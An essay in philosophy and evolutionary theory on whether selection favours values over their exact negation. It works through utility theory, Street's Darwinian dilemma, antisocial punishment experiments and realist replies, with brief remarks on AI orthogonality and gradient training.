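# Does selection favour values over their opposites?

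## What it means to negate a set of values, and what selection acts on

A set of values ranks outcomes from worse to better. Reversing the ranking gives the opposite set, in which the best outcome becomes the worst and the worst becomes the best. The reversed ranking is as orderly as the original, and logic alone gives no reason to prefer either, though most people find the reversed one perverse because it puts misery above comfort and the death of one's children above their health. Selection might still favour one over the other. Selection here means any process that keeps or copies some variants more than others because of what they do, such as natural selection, animal breeding, market competition or the training of AI systems.

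Two arguments about selection seem to conflict. The philosopher Sharon Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, points out that a creature which took danger to itself as a reason to act would run off cliffs, and its values would disappear when it died. Some writers on AI hold that any agent able to plan needs to stay in operation and gather resources, whatever its final aims, so an agent with reversed aims would look after itself as well as any other. Whether the two arguments conflict depends on what "reversed", "selection" and "favour" mean, and each of these words has more than one use.

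### A utility function and its negation

Decision theorists describe an agent's values with a utility function U, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We can measure how much the traveller likes Bangkok relative to the other two by varying the odds of a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam until the traveller is indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a three-in-four chance of Cardiff, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The negation, −U, puts a minus sign in front of every number.

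| Outcome | U | −U | 1 − U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bangkok | 3/4 | −3/4 | 1/4 |
| Cardiff | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The last column describes the same agent as −U does. Only the order and relative spacing of the numbers matter, so one may multiply a utility function by any positive number and add any constant, much as one converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. The minus signs in the −U column therefore don't mean that the agent dislikes every outcome, and adding 1 removes them. Multiplying by −1, however, gives a different agent, who would pay to swap Cardiff for Amsterdam and whose goal is the negation of the first agent's. Preferences over gambles reverse too, so wherever the first traveller prefers a sure thing to a lottery, the second prefers the lottery. They agree only where the first is indifferent. For example, both are indifferent between Bangkok and the three-in-four lottery,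 which under −U has the same value as Bangkok, 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × (−1) = −3/4.

Could consistency rule one of them out? John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s which preferences a utility function can represent. There are four axioms:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
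- Continuity: for any option that ranks between two others, some lottery over the outer two is exactly as good as it.
- Independence: mixing the same third option, at the same odds, into both sides of a comparison does not change its direction.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent maximises the expected value of some utility function U. The expected value of −U in any lottery is minus the expected value of U, so ranking lotteries by −U reverses the original order. Since −U is also a utility function, the reversed order satisfies all four axioms too. We can also check the axioms directly, starting with transitivity. If the reversed agent ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, then the original agent ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C. The original agent therefore ranks A at least as high as C, so the reversed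 agent ranks C at least as high as A. Similar arguments work for the other axioms.

Dropping an axiom does not help distinguish U from −U. Many people break independence in a well-known set of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais, and some philosophers think they are right to, but the reverse of an ordering that breaks independence also breaks it. The "money pump", the standard argument for transitivity, does not help either. Someone with circular preferences will pay a little at each step of a series of trades and end up with what they started with, but an agent with −U has no circular preferences to exploit. Some have argued that optimisation weeds out agents who are open to such losses. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is sceptical of that argument, but even if it succeeds, optimisation removes agents with circular preferences, not those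 with U or −U.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that John Broome takes utility to measure how good outcomes objectively are, not how much someone prefers them. On this reading, U and −U cannot both be right unless all outcomes are equally good. But the mathematics is the same on either reading, so we need other information to determine whether U or −U is right.

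Much of the philosophical literature is about reversals looser than −U. Street reverses single judgements, for instance by imagining someone who counts a benefit to survival as a reason against an act. Inverted values reverse many or most of the usual judgements, but they need not be anybody's exact negation. Three outcomes can be ranked in six ways without ties, and only one of these exactly reverses the traveller's ranking. Ten outcomes can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, and still only one is the exact reverse. A traveller who swaps Amsterdam and Bangkok but keeps Cardiff on top has reversed one comparison out of three.

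Conversely, negating a goal may leave unchanged a judgement that one would expect it to reverse. Suppose a collector cares only about how many stamps exist. The negation is an agent who wants fewer stamps, not one who wants to die, because survival was never part of the collector's utility function U. So a proof that creatures die out when they treat danger as attractive would not by itself be a proof about −U.

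### What selection works on

Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions: individuals in a population differ (variation), the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce (differential fitness), and parents pass these advantages or handicaps on to their offspring (heredity). While all three hold, the population evolves. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory. The conditions are less demanding than people tend to assume. Cultural inheritance can satisfy the third, so genes aren't necessary, and selection can happen without scarcity. Lewontin's example is two bacterial strains growing in more broth than they can use; if one divides faster, there is selection between them.

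The slower strain in that broth keeps growing in number while its share of the population shrinks. Inverted values could likewise lose share for a long time without anyone dying for holding them. They would disappear altogether only under some further condition, such as a cap on the size of the population.

The Price equation, which *Qualia & Natural Selection (2025)* applies to the evolution of consciousness, puts the matter in symbols:

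Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is some trait, z̄ is its average in the population, and w is an individual's fitness, scaled so that the average is 1. The first term, selection, is the covariance between the trait and fitness. The second covers any change in the trait between parent and offspring. Suppose half of a population has U and half has −U, and let z be 1 for those with −U and 0 for the rest. If the −U half leaves 0.5 offspring each and the U half 1.5, the covariance is −1/4, and with faithful inheritance the share of −U drops from a half to a quarter in one generation. If both halves leave the same number, the covariance is zero and selection does nothing, even if −U is repugnant. The second term can change the population's values without any selection, for example when teachers persuade the children of −U parents to give up their parents' values, and it can be larger than the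 first.

Values affect this equation only through behaviour. Biologists use "interactor" for something that interacts with its environment as a whole in a way that makes copying unequal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection*, selection acts directly on interactors. A hawk catches the mouse that stays in the open, whatever the mouse wanted. A mouse that wanted to die but believed that eating is fatal and hiding is dangerous would eat and hide, and would leave as many young as a neighbour with ordinary wishes and beliefs. The example is far-fetched, because the false beliefs would have to cancel the wish in every situation the mouse meets, but as long as they did, selection could not act on the wish.

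In real animals, values usually lead to conduct much more directly. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, describes values as internal stand-ins for natural selection. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. The more directly values lead to conduct, the more closely selection on conduct is also selection on values. Heredity also limits which values selection can act on. Street thinks it implausible that people inherit a full judgement such as "one ought to help those who help you" through their genes, but they could inherit a more basic pull, like the one a bird may feel towards feeding its chicks. Lewontin allows for cultural inheritance, so selection could also act on full judgements, provided that people copy them faithfully enough.

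The answer also depends on the unit of selection. Lewontin describes a mutant in the mould *Aspergillus* whose abnormal particles multiply faster than the normal ones inside a cell, but a cell with only abnormal particles dies. Selection therefore favours the mutant within cells but removes it in competition between cells. It would likewise act in opposite directions on a value that is good for a group and bad for its members, or the reverse.

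What counts as fitness depends on the kind of selection. In nature it is success at leaving descendants, and nobody chooses that standard. In breeding, people decide which animals reproduce. All three of Lewontin's conditions still hold, but the breeder can select for docility this decade and ferocity the next. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more that foresighted agents direct it, and that AI development so far resembles domestication. They add that AI systems which "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision would be subject to natural selection, the harsher kind.

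Gradient training, the method behind today's language models, has no population of rivals in the ordinary sense. An algorithm scores a model's output with a loss function L, where lower is better, and makes the small change to the model's parameters s that would reduce the loss fastest. The parameters become s − η∇L, where η sets the size of the step. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection (2026)* counts this as selection, and answers the objection that the gradient steers the variation by pointing out that breeders steer it too. Gradient training also resembles evolution mathematically. *Direct From Darwin (2026)* notes that Russell Lande's equation for evolving traits, Δz̄ = G∇ln W̄, is gradient ascent. The average trait changes in a direction that increases the logarithm of mean fitness W̄, at a rate that depends on the heritable variation G.

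When we compare U with −U, however, natural selection and training differ greatly. A developer can put a minus sign in front of the loss L, and the same algorithm will then push the model the opposite way just as readily, but no one can reverse the requirement that organisms leave descendants. A finding that natural selection removes some inverted value therefore applies to training only if the training objective penalises the same conduct.

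### Final goals, instrumental goals and intelligence

An agent's final goals are the things it wants for their own sake, and its instrumental goals are the things it wants because they help it get those. The traveller's final goal is to be in Cardiff, and having a ticket is an instrumental goal. A utility function over outcomes records the final goals, and the agent's preferences among acts follow from that function together with its beliefs. Expected utility maximisation is a standard for how well an agent pursues its ends, and Tarsney writes that it is "compatible with any ranking of final outcomes".

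The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this separation into a claim about minds called the orthogonality thesis. It holds that, in principle, an agent's intelligence places almost no limit on what its final goals could be. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A superintelligent machine might, for example, devote itself to counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom notes that the thesis concerns what is possible, not what is easy to build. If U is a possible final goal for an intelligent agent, −U is too, since it takes only one more symbol to write down. Bostrom adds that very complex goals need a lot of memory, but this applies equally to U and −U.

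An obvious objection to Bostrom's thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is really good and be motivated by it. If David Hume was right that beliefs never motivate without a desire, the objection fails. Bostrom argues that the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong, because a strong enough desire could override any motivation the beliefs supplied, or high intelligence might not bring those beliefs with it. He also borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational in some fuller sense of the word, yet he could still plan flawlessly. These replies depend on the narrow definition of intelligence, which will be rejected by anyone who thinks that understanding the world really well requires moral understanding.

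Heylighen argues on different grounds that orthogonality does not apply to language models. No agent can examine every possible consequence of its acts (he puts the number of possible lines of play in chess at about 4 × 10^88), so any real intelligence needs values to decide what is worth attending to. Knowledge and values evolved together in living things, and language models learn both at once from human writing.

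This is a plausible account of where their values come from, and it gives a reason to expect human-like values to be common among them. It is a much weaker argument against −U, because whatever makes a large difference to U makes an equally large difference to −U. An agent seeking pain must notice the same thorns as an agent avoiding it. The need for a filter of relevance counts against goals with no connection to what an agent has learned about, but not against the reverse of a goal the agent already understands.

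### Three ways the symmetry might break

One side might be more common than the other. Far more people think their survival is worth protecting than think the opposite, whatever produced that difference. As a baseline, Tarsney models ignorance of an agent's goals with a probability distribution that stays the same when outcomes swap utilities. Under that assumption, every strict ranking is exactly as likely as its reverse. Extending this to exact negations, which also preserve the spacing between outcomes, requires also assuming that U and 1 − U are equally likely. Swapping the traveller's utilities for Amsterdam and Cardiff leaves Bangkok at 3/4, whereas exact negation would put it at 1/4. If one side is more common among real agents, something caused that, but not necessarily selection. The agents' makers may have wanted one side and never built agents with the other.

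One side might last longer than the other. This could be tested by starting U and −U in equal numbers, under the same conditions, and seeing which is still around later. Bostrom notes in his caveats that a very intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long. A mind with the opposite desire would not have this problem. The orthogonality thesis allows a mind to combine high intelligence with a desire to be stupid, but the desire works against the intelligence. A goal's rarity is not evidence that it would fail to last, because a negated goal that nobody has ever built might last as well as any other once built.

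One side might also be correct. Value realists think some truths about what is good, or about what we have reason to do, do not depend on anyone's attitudes. If they are right, the correct values could belong to a small minority or to an extinct species, and counting survivors would not show which values are correct without a further premise connecting survival with value. Antirealists deny that such truths exist, so for them "correct" can only mean correct by the standards of some set of attitudes. A surviving population with −U would meet that condition as easily as one with U.

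## The argument that creatures with inverted values die out

### Spencer's pleasures and Darwin's bees

In the 1870s the philosopher Herbert Spencer argued that evolution must have tied pleasure to whatever keeps a creature alive. He defined pleasure as a feeling we try to bring into consciousness and keep there, and pain as a feeling we try to get rid of. Creatures that found harmful acts pleasant and beneficial acts painful would persist in the harmful acts, avoid the beneficial ones and soon die out. Spencer thought the same held for living things without feelings. A plant whose roots grew away from water, or whose leaves bent towards the dark, would die.

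Under these definitions, the argument is about what creatures seek and avoid. William James raised the further question of whether the states they seek must also feel good.

Spencer claimed only that the match holds on average. He admitted that drinkers and gamblers chase pleasures that harm them, and he blamed changed living conditions, since people whose ancestors wandered in forests and ate wild food now had to cope with towns and offices. He thought hunger, cold and other bodily sensations still guide people fairly well, and that emotions do so less reliably. So a harmful taste can last a long time if it has only recently become harmful or if its owner has other advantages that make up for it.

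Charles Darwin gave an apparent counterexample in *The Descent of Man*. He thought any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect nearly matched ours, though not necessarily a conscience like ours. If people grew up in exactly the same conditions as hive bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, as worker bees do, mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

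Two of Darwin's contemporaries objected. Henry Sidgwick felt sure that a superior bee would aspire to a milder solution. Darwin doubted this, pointing to human societies that practised female infanticide. Frances Cobbe complained that the principles of social duty would be "reversed". Darwin replied that she had overlooked that bees acquired their instincts for the good of the community. The bees' values are inverted by the standards of human family feeling, but they suit the way bees live.

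The two claims are compatible. Spencer's creature seeks what harms it under the conditions it lives in, whereas the bees' killings help the hive under theirs. The values that selection works against therefore depend on the species and its surroundings, and may include some that most people hold dear.

### Street's two lists

Street starts from the premise that value judgements can greatly affect reproduction. She imagines a creature that runs off cliffs, seeks out its predators and, if it counts kinship as a reason to harm someone, attacks its offspring. A creature with the opposite tendencies would leave more descendants. We should therefore expect strong selection on what creatures value, and expect people today to make mostly the kinds of judgement that helped their ancestors reproduce. To check this, she compares six common judgements about reasons with six reversed ones.

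| | Common judgement | Reversed judgement (1′ to 6′) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If an act would help you survive, that counts for it | That counts against it |
| 2 | If an act would benefit a relative, that counts for it | That counts against it |
| 3 | We owe more to our own children than to strangers | We owe more to strangers than to our own children |
| 4 | If someone treated you well, you have reason to treat them well | You have reason to harm them |
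| 5 | Altruists deserve admiration and reward | Altruists deserve dislike and punishment |
| 6 | If someone harmed you on purpose, you have reason to shun them or want them punished | You have reason to seek their company and reward them |

People in very different periods and cultures accept judgements like those in the first list, while those in the second are rarely among anyone's deepest commitments. Street explains the first judgement directly by survival. She explains the next two by kin selection, in which genes spread because their carriers help relatives who have copies of them, and the last three by reciprocal altruism, in which helping benefits the helper because the recipient later returns the help. She also cites chimpanzees, which seem to treat being groomed or given food by another chimpanzee as counting in favour of helping it in return. She concludes that selection has had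 an enormous influence on the content of human values, and uses this as the first premise of a dilemma for value realists.

The lists are good evidence that selection shaped human values, but weaker evidence that it removed the reversed ones. Street's comparison leaves out animals that are indifferent to survival. They would also do worse than animals that looked after themselves, so selection could have produced the first list by removing them. Creatures with the full second list may never have existed in any number. We have to rely on the reasoning in the cliff example to conclude that they would have died out, since today's values would look much the same whether selection had removed them or only indifferent ones.

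Street makes two qualifications. The first is that selection acted directly on what she calls "basic evaluative tendencies", because they were heritable, and on full value judgements only through them. These tendencies are unreflective, wordless inclinations to experience one thing as calling for another, such as pulls towards protecting one's young or returning a favour. They came long before any creature could put a judgement into words and question it.

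People can therefore notice a tendency in themselves, reject it and act against it. Street thinks it likely that selection mostly favoured flexible values, with strong predispositions only on core matters such as survival, offspring and reciprocity. Her argument needs a claim about what people would value if they had evolved differently. If humans had evolved like social insects, for example, they might see their own survival as good only so far as it served the community, and their considered judgements would differ accordingly. Selection on genes may, however, do little to remove a reversed judgement that someone reaches through reflection or learns from a teacher, provided that the teacher keeps finding new pupils.

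Her philosophical conclusions are also conditional on the evolutionary facts being roughly as she supposes. She warns against treating every trait as an adaptation, and says she is sceptical of the details of her own account but confident enough of its outline. In a note she adds that the cliff example assumes the creature is motivated by its own judgements and that none of its other judgements cancel their effect. A mother who found danger attractive, but felt an overriding duty to stay with her young, would keep away from cliffs for as long as they needed her.

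### How much each reversal would cost

Holding 1′ need not be instantly fatal. It would be if danger determined every choice, as it does for the cliff-runner, but under 1′ helping one survive only counts against an act, and other considerations can outweigh that. An animal might eat because it likes the taste, even though it counts the nourishment as a drawback. If such animals left 1% fewer offspring than their neighbours, their numbers relative to the neighbours' would halve about every 69 generations. If they started as half the population, they would still be about a third of it after 69 generations.

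The effect of 2′ on reproduction depends on the species and on which relatives it is directed at. A mammal that refused to suckle her young because it would do them good could live in perfect health, and might even outlive her neighbours, but she would leave no descendants. The same attitude would have little effect in a fish that scatters its eggs and swims away, since it never meets its offspring. Towards certain relatives, 2′ can be useful. Darwin thought natural selection had almost certainly produced "hatred between the nearest relations" in bees, where killing relatives served the community.

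Putting strangers' children first, as in 3′, need not harm the population as a whole. Suppose every parent has one child and ten units of care, and gives three units to that child and seven to strangers' children. Each child still receives ten units, three from its parent and seven from other people. If one parent instead gives seven units to her own child and three to strangers' children, her child receives fourteen, seven from her and seven from the others. If care helps children survive, her preference spreads. In a population of parents like her, a lone parent with 3′ would have a child who receives only six units, while the others receive ten, so in this example 3′ declines whether it is rare or common.

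Returning harm for help (4′) is little disadvantage between strangers who will never meet again, apart from the effort of doing the harm. It becomes a serious disadvantage when people meet repeatedly, remember how others treated them and can choose whom to help. Rewarding people who do one harm (6′) encourages more harm, at least from anyone able to learn that it is rewarded. Yet Street mentions an animal that comes close to 6′. When a male lion kills a lioness's cubs, she does not hold it against him and soon becomes receptive to his advances. Shunning him would not bring the cubs back, and he may be the best available father for the next litter.

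Game theory offers another case in which a little reversed reciprocity can help. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The well-known strategy tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, roughly in line with judgements 4 and 6. But if one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns defecting from then on. Anti-tit-for-tat does the opposite of the other player's last move, which combines 4′ and 6′. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) proposes combining the two strategies.

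We can see how that might work by following one accident. Ann defects by mistake while Ben cooperates, and Ann then switches to anti-tit-for-tat.

| Round | Ann | Ben (tit-for-tat) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects by mistake | Cooperates |
| 2 | Defects, because Ben cooperated | Defects, because Ann defected |
| 3 | Cooperates, because Ben defected | Defects, because Ann defected |
| 4 | Cooperates, because Ben defected | Cooperates, because Ann cooperated |

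Ann can now go back to tit-for-tat, and both will keep cooperating. Her reversed reciprocity works because Ben plays ordinary tit-for-tat and because she soon gives it up. If she kept playing anti-tit-for-tat, she would defect in round 5, since Ben had just cooperated.

### Antisocial punishment

Economists have seen people pay to punish others who had done nothing worse than cooperate, although judgement 5′, that altruists deserve punishment, sounds as far-fetched as running off cliffs. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same experiment with 1,120 university students in 16 cities. The students played in anonymous groups of four. In each of ten rounds, everyone received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, including the contributor. The contributor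 therefore lost 0.6 tokens for each one put in, while the group as a whole gained 0.6. Each member earned 32 tokens in a round if everyone contributed everything, and 20 if nobody contributed.

In one version of the game, players could also punish each other after seeing what everyone had contributed. Taking three tokens from another player cost the punisher one. Herrmann and colleagues call punishment antisocial if the target contributed at least as much as the punisher. Antisocial punishment occurred in all 16 cities, but it was rare in Boston and common in Muscat. In some cities, it was as harsh as the punishment of players who had contributed less than the punisher.

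The option to punish had very different effects from one city to another. These are the average contributions, out of 20 tokens, in six of the cities:

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Contributions were higher with punishment in 11 of the 16 cities, though the evidence for this was weak in some of them. The other five showed no significant difference. Cities with more antisocial punishment had lower contributions, with a rank correlation of −0.90. Among groups, each extra point of average antisocial punishment was associated with 2.2 fewer tokens contributed in later rounds, or 1.3 fewer after allowing for differences between cities. Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries with a weaker rule of law, and in those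 where people were more willing to excuse tax evasion and fare-dodging.

We can't tell from their conduct whether these students held 5′, because it fits several motives, including some on the first list. Herrmann and colleagues think revenge is a likely explanation in most cities. Players did not know who had punished them, but a low contributor could guess that it was a high contributor and retaliate, which would be acting on judgement 6 against a suspect. Other players may have wanted to finish ahead of their rivals, since each act of punishment left the punisher two tokens better off relative to the target. The motive nearest to 5′ is resentment of do-gooders for making everyone else look bad.

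Andrews (2025), in *Who punishes?*, reanalysed the data and found that larger contributions did not bring more punishment in any city. Each extra token contributed generally reduced the punishment a player received by 0.05 to 0.10 tokens, though in Riyadh and Muscat there was no significant relationship. Players who contributed nothing did sometimes punish cooperators, but they punished other non-contributors more often. So antisocial punishment is real and does a lot of damage, but these students did not generally punish people for being generous, even where antisocial punishment was most common.

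The experiments measured tokens rather than descendants, so they don't show whether selection would remove antisocial punishers. Theorists study that question with models in which strategies with higher payoffs spread. For years most of these models allowed players to punish only those who failed to cooperate. Rand and Nowak (2011), in *The evolution of antisocial punishment in optional public goods games*, allowed every kind of punishment in a game that players could also decline to join. Selection then favoured substantial antisocial punishment under a wide range of conditions, and punishment no longer increased cooperation. A review, *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017), likewise reports that adding antisocial punishment to this kind of game returns cooperation to about its level without any punishment. *The evolution of punishing institutions* (2020) reports a more hopeful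 result from a different game, in which contributing to the punishment of others is itself a public matter. In that game, punishment of free-riders evolves even when antisocial punishers are present.

García and Traulsen (2019), in *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, show that the outcome depends heavily on what players know about each other. Their players can give up some of their payoff to support an institution that fines non-contributors, one that fines contributors, both or neither. The two institutions are equally complex, so any difference in their success must come from competition between strategies. When players cannot see which institutions exist, contributors who support fining non-contributors cannot invade a population of non-contributors who support fining contributors, or the reverse. When all the strategies compete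 under this condition, antisocial punishers never become common for long, but their presence lowers cooperation by about 6%.

When players can see the institutions before deciding whether to contribute, antisocial punishment stops being a threat. Most of the population become opportunists, who support no institution and contribute only when they would be fined for not doing so. A minority pay for the institution that fines non-contributors. In the standard case, players form groups of five, each contribution of 1 produces 3 for the other members to share, and supporting an institution costs 0.7. A supporter gets 3 − 1 − 0.7 = 1.3. An opportunist gets 3 − 1 = 2 if at least one of the other four members is a supporter, and otherwise nothing. If x is the share of opportunists, the chance that none of the four is a supporter is x⁴, and the two types do equally well when

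2(1 − x⁴) = 1.3

This gives x ≈ 0.77, so supporters make up about 23% of the population. Suppose a single defector arrives who supports fining contributors. At best, the newcomer gains 3 from everyone else's contributions, pays 0.7 for the antisocial institution and is fined 1.5 once, which leaves 0.8. That is less than 1.3, so the newcomer's strategy does not spread.

Whether 5′ survives therefore depends on which punishments other people support and whether everyone can see them. The creature that runs off cliffs, by contrast, would die whatever its neighbours did.

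### Values that make no difference to fitness

Selection acts on values only through behaviour, so it neither favours nor removes a reversed value that never affects how many descendants its holder has. One forager might think it better for distant lifeless planets to be beautiful, while another thinks it better for them to be ugly. If this difference doesn't affect what they do, the two opinions remain as symmetrical as U and −U are in logic. If one of them loses friends by talking about it, the opinion does affect fitness, but only because of how other people react.

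A value can also start to affect survival when the surroundings change. Before people learned to distil spirits, a taste for strong drink would have had the same effect on survival as a distaste for it. Afterwards the two tastes led to different behaviour, and the taste for drink could shorten lives. Spencer's drunkard may have inherited a liking that did his ancestors no harm.

Creatures also hold many values at once. A creature with the exact negation of an ordinary person's values would reverse that person's views on survival and children, but also on lifeless planets. If it acted on its values as directly as Street's creature does, it would die in a fall from a cliff, and its view on planets would be lost too, despite having done it no harm. Another creature that shared this view on planets but valued survival and children in the usual way would leave as many descendants as anyone else.

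## Whether survival of a value shows that it is correct

The survival of creatures that value their own lives does not by itself show that they are right and the cliff-runner was wrong, though a value realist may want to say both. Street argues that realists have no plausible premise connecting survival with value and should therefore give up realism.

### The Darwinian dilemma

Street's argument starts from the claim that selection greatly influenced what people value. Realists believe that some truths about value don't depend on what anyone would think, even after long reflection. Selection's influence is either related to those truths or unrelated to them, and Street thinks both answers are a problem for realists.

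If the values that selection favoured bear no relation to the values that are correct, most of our value judgements are probably false, because a vast number of such judgements are possible. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which might arrive, but only by luck.

How much luck we would need depends on how many judgements could have gone wrong separately. Street compares six pairs of common and reversed judgements. If exactly one judgement in each pair is true, and a fair coin had picked our side of each pair, we would have a 1 in 64 chance of being right about all six. If a single toss had picked between the two whole lists, and one list was entirely true, the chance would be 1 in 2. So if the only candidates were U and −U, a match between selection and truth would not be astonishing, but a 1 in 2 chance would give us no reason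 to be confident in either.

People may not be able to correct mistaken values by reflecting on them. Street accepts that reflection has changed human values a great deal, but reflecting on a value judgement means testing it against other value judgements. If those came from a process unrelated to the truth, the test is no more reliable than the judgement being tested. McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, likewise argues that moral reflection depends on an evolved grasp of moral properties that comes before any reflection. Someone who began with the reversed judgements and reflected carefully might only make them more consistent with each other.

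The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks liberal values, including the rejection of slavery and torture, spread over the last few centuries because people gradually came to see moral truths. This spread was too fast for genetic evolution to explain. However, trade, imitation and persuasion could also have spread these values, and all three can spread false beliefs as well as true ones.

If selection and the truths about value are related, the obvious explanation is that grasping those truths helped our ancestors to reproduce. Derek Parfit suggested that responding to reasons may have been humans' special advantage, as speed is the cheetah's. Street treats this "tracking account" as a scientific hypothesis and compares it with a rival, the "adaptive link account". On the rival account, a value judgement connects a situation with a useful response, much as a reflex pulls a hand off a hot surface.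 For example, parents who thought they should care for their children did so, and more of their children lived.

Adding that the parents' judgement was true doesn't help explain why it spread. It is also unclear how grasping such a truth could have helped. An animal that fails to notice a fire gets burned, but failing to notice an independent truth about value does it no comparable harm unless its behaviour also changes. The adaptive link account also explains judgements that many people now think false, such as that outsiders deserve worse treatment than members of one's own group. The tracking account can't explain those judgements by their truth.

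Some realists might say that the ability to grasp value truths was a by-product of other abilities, as the ability to do astrophysics presumably was. Street replies that such a specialised ability is unlikely to arise by accident, just as an eye is. If those other abilities already had some connection with value truths, realists must explain where that connection came from, and they face the same dilemma again.

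Her argument applies to evolution and to any other cause that influenced our values enough, if we can explain that influence without mentioning truths about value. Upbringing could meet both conditions.

Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't support inverted values. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, illustrate this with a pill that makes people believe baobab trees are native to Australia. If you learn that you have taken it, you should stop trusting that belief, but you haven't learned that it is false. Likewise, learning that selection made us value survival would not show that survival is bad. Street rejects realism rather than conclude that we know nothing about value, which she finds too implausible to accept.

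### Third-factor replies

Street claimed that tracking was the only relation between selection and value truths that a realist could offer. Several realists have since proposed another, in what are called third-factor replies. They argue that one further fact explains both what selection favoured and what is valuable. Two clocks can likewise agree without either influencing the other, because the same person set both.

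In *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, Enoch (2010) takes the challenge to be strongest as a demand to explain why our beliefs about value match truths that don't depend on them. He links the two with the premise that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection favours creatures that pursue survival, so it favours judging that things which help one survive are good. If survival is good, many of these judgements are true, even though their truth had no part in producing them.

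In *Darwin and Moral Realism*, Skarsaune starts from the premise that pleasure is usually good, and pain usually bad, for the person who feels it. Evolution led people to enjoy nourishing food, sex, status and their children's welfare, and people tend to judge that what they enjoy is good. Evolution did not make pleasure good, but if pleasure is good, those judgements are mostly true.

Skarsaune does not rely on the premise that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. If that premise is false, he says, then people are wrong about a huge range of things, such as whether to have an anaesthetic before root-canal surgery or whether pain is a reason not to hit oneself with a hammer. Many or most of our value beliefs would then be false whatever evolution had done. Everyone should accept that this would follow, so it is no objection to realism that realism implies it.

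Skarsaune allows that some evolved tendencies that don't work through pleasure and pain may have misled people, but he thinks these are weaker than the ones that do. He points out that Christian ethics rejects returning ill for ill, Nietzsche rejected the admiration of altruism, and most people he knows reject favouring their own group. This is weak evidence, since people can reject a tendency in principle and still let it guide most of their judgements. Skarsaune calls this part of his case less conclusive than the rest.

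Erik Wielenberg's version concerns rights. Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, sums up its third factor as consciousness. Believing that one has rights takes a fairly sophisticated mind, and Wielenberg holds that any creature with such a mind has rights. If so, any creature that believes it has rights is correct.

### The mirror test

Koon comes close to asking whether a population with inverted values could defend them in the same way. He argues that if we set our moral intuitions aside, we have no more reason to base goodness on survival and well-being than on "death and misery". He does not describe a population that bases goodness on death and misery, but we can construct one for each reply by reversing that reply's linking premise.

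| Reply | Linking premise | Reversed premise | Belief it would vindicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enoch | Survival is at least somewhat good | Survival is at least somewhat bad | Things that shorten life are good |
| Skarsaune | Pleasure is usually good, pain usually bad | Pleasure is usually bad, pain usually good | Enjoyable activities are bad |
| Wielenberg | Any creature able to think about its rights has them | No creature able to think about its rights has them | We have no rights |

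In each row, the reversed premise supports the belief in the last column just as well as the original premise supports the usual belief. But a third-factor reply also needs an account of how the believers came by their belief, and this is hard to give for the first row. Creatures that acted directly on the belief that survival is bad would die out. If survival really were bad, natural selection would be pushing creatures away from the truth. Any cliff-runners still alive could use this to explain why everyone else was wrong, but they would have to put their own correct belief down to accident.

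This asymmetry favours Enoch's premise, but another kind of selection removes it. A keeper might feed and guard a herd of intelligent animals, and breed only from those that think survival is bad. A philosopher in the herd could argue that breeding favoured the belief that survival is bad, that this belief is true, and that breeding therefore led the herd to the truth. The argument has the same form as Enoch's. No process in the wild produced the belief, and the keeper provides one without giving anybody evidence about whether survival is good.

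The case in the second row could arise without a keeper. A community could enjoy its food, eat as much as its neighbours and feel that it is doing wrong. Its members judge that eating is bad because it is pleasant, so if pleasure is bad, they are right. They could also use Skarsaune's other argument and say that if pleasure isn't usually bad, most of their value beliefs are false whatever their history. Both communities can truthfully say their own version of this, though they can't both be right about pleasure. Skarsaune's argument shows that a realist can accept evolution, and it would show the same for a realist with the opposite values.

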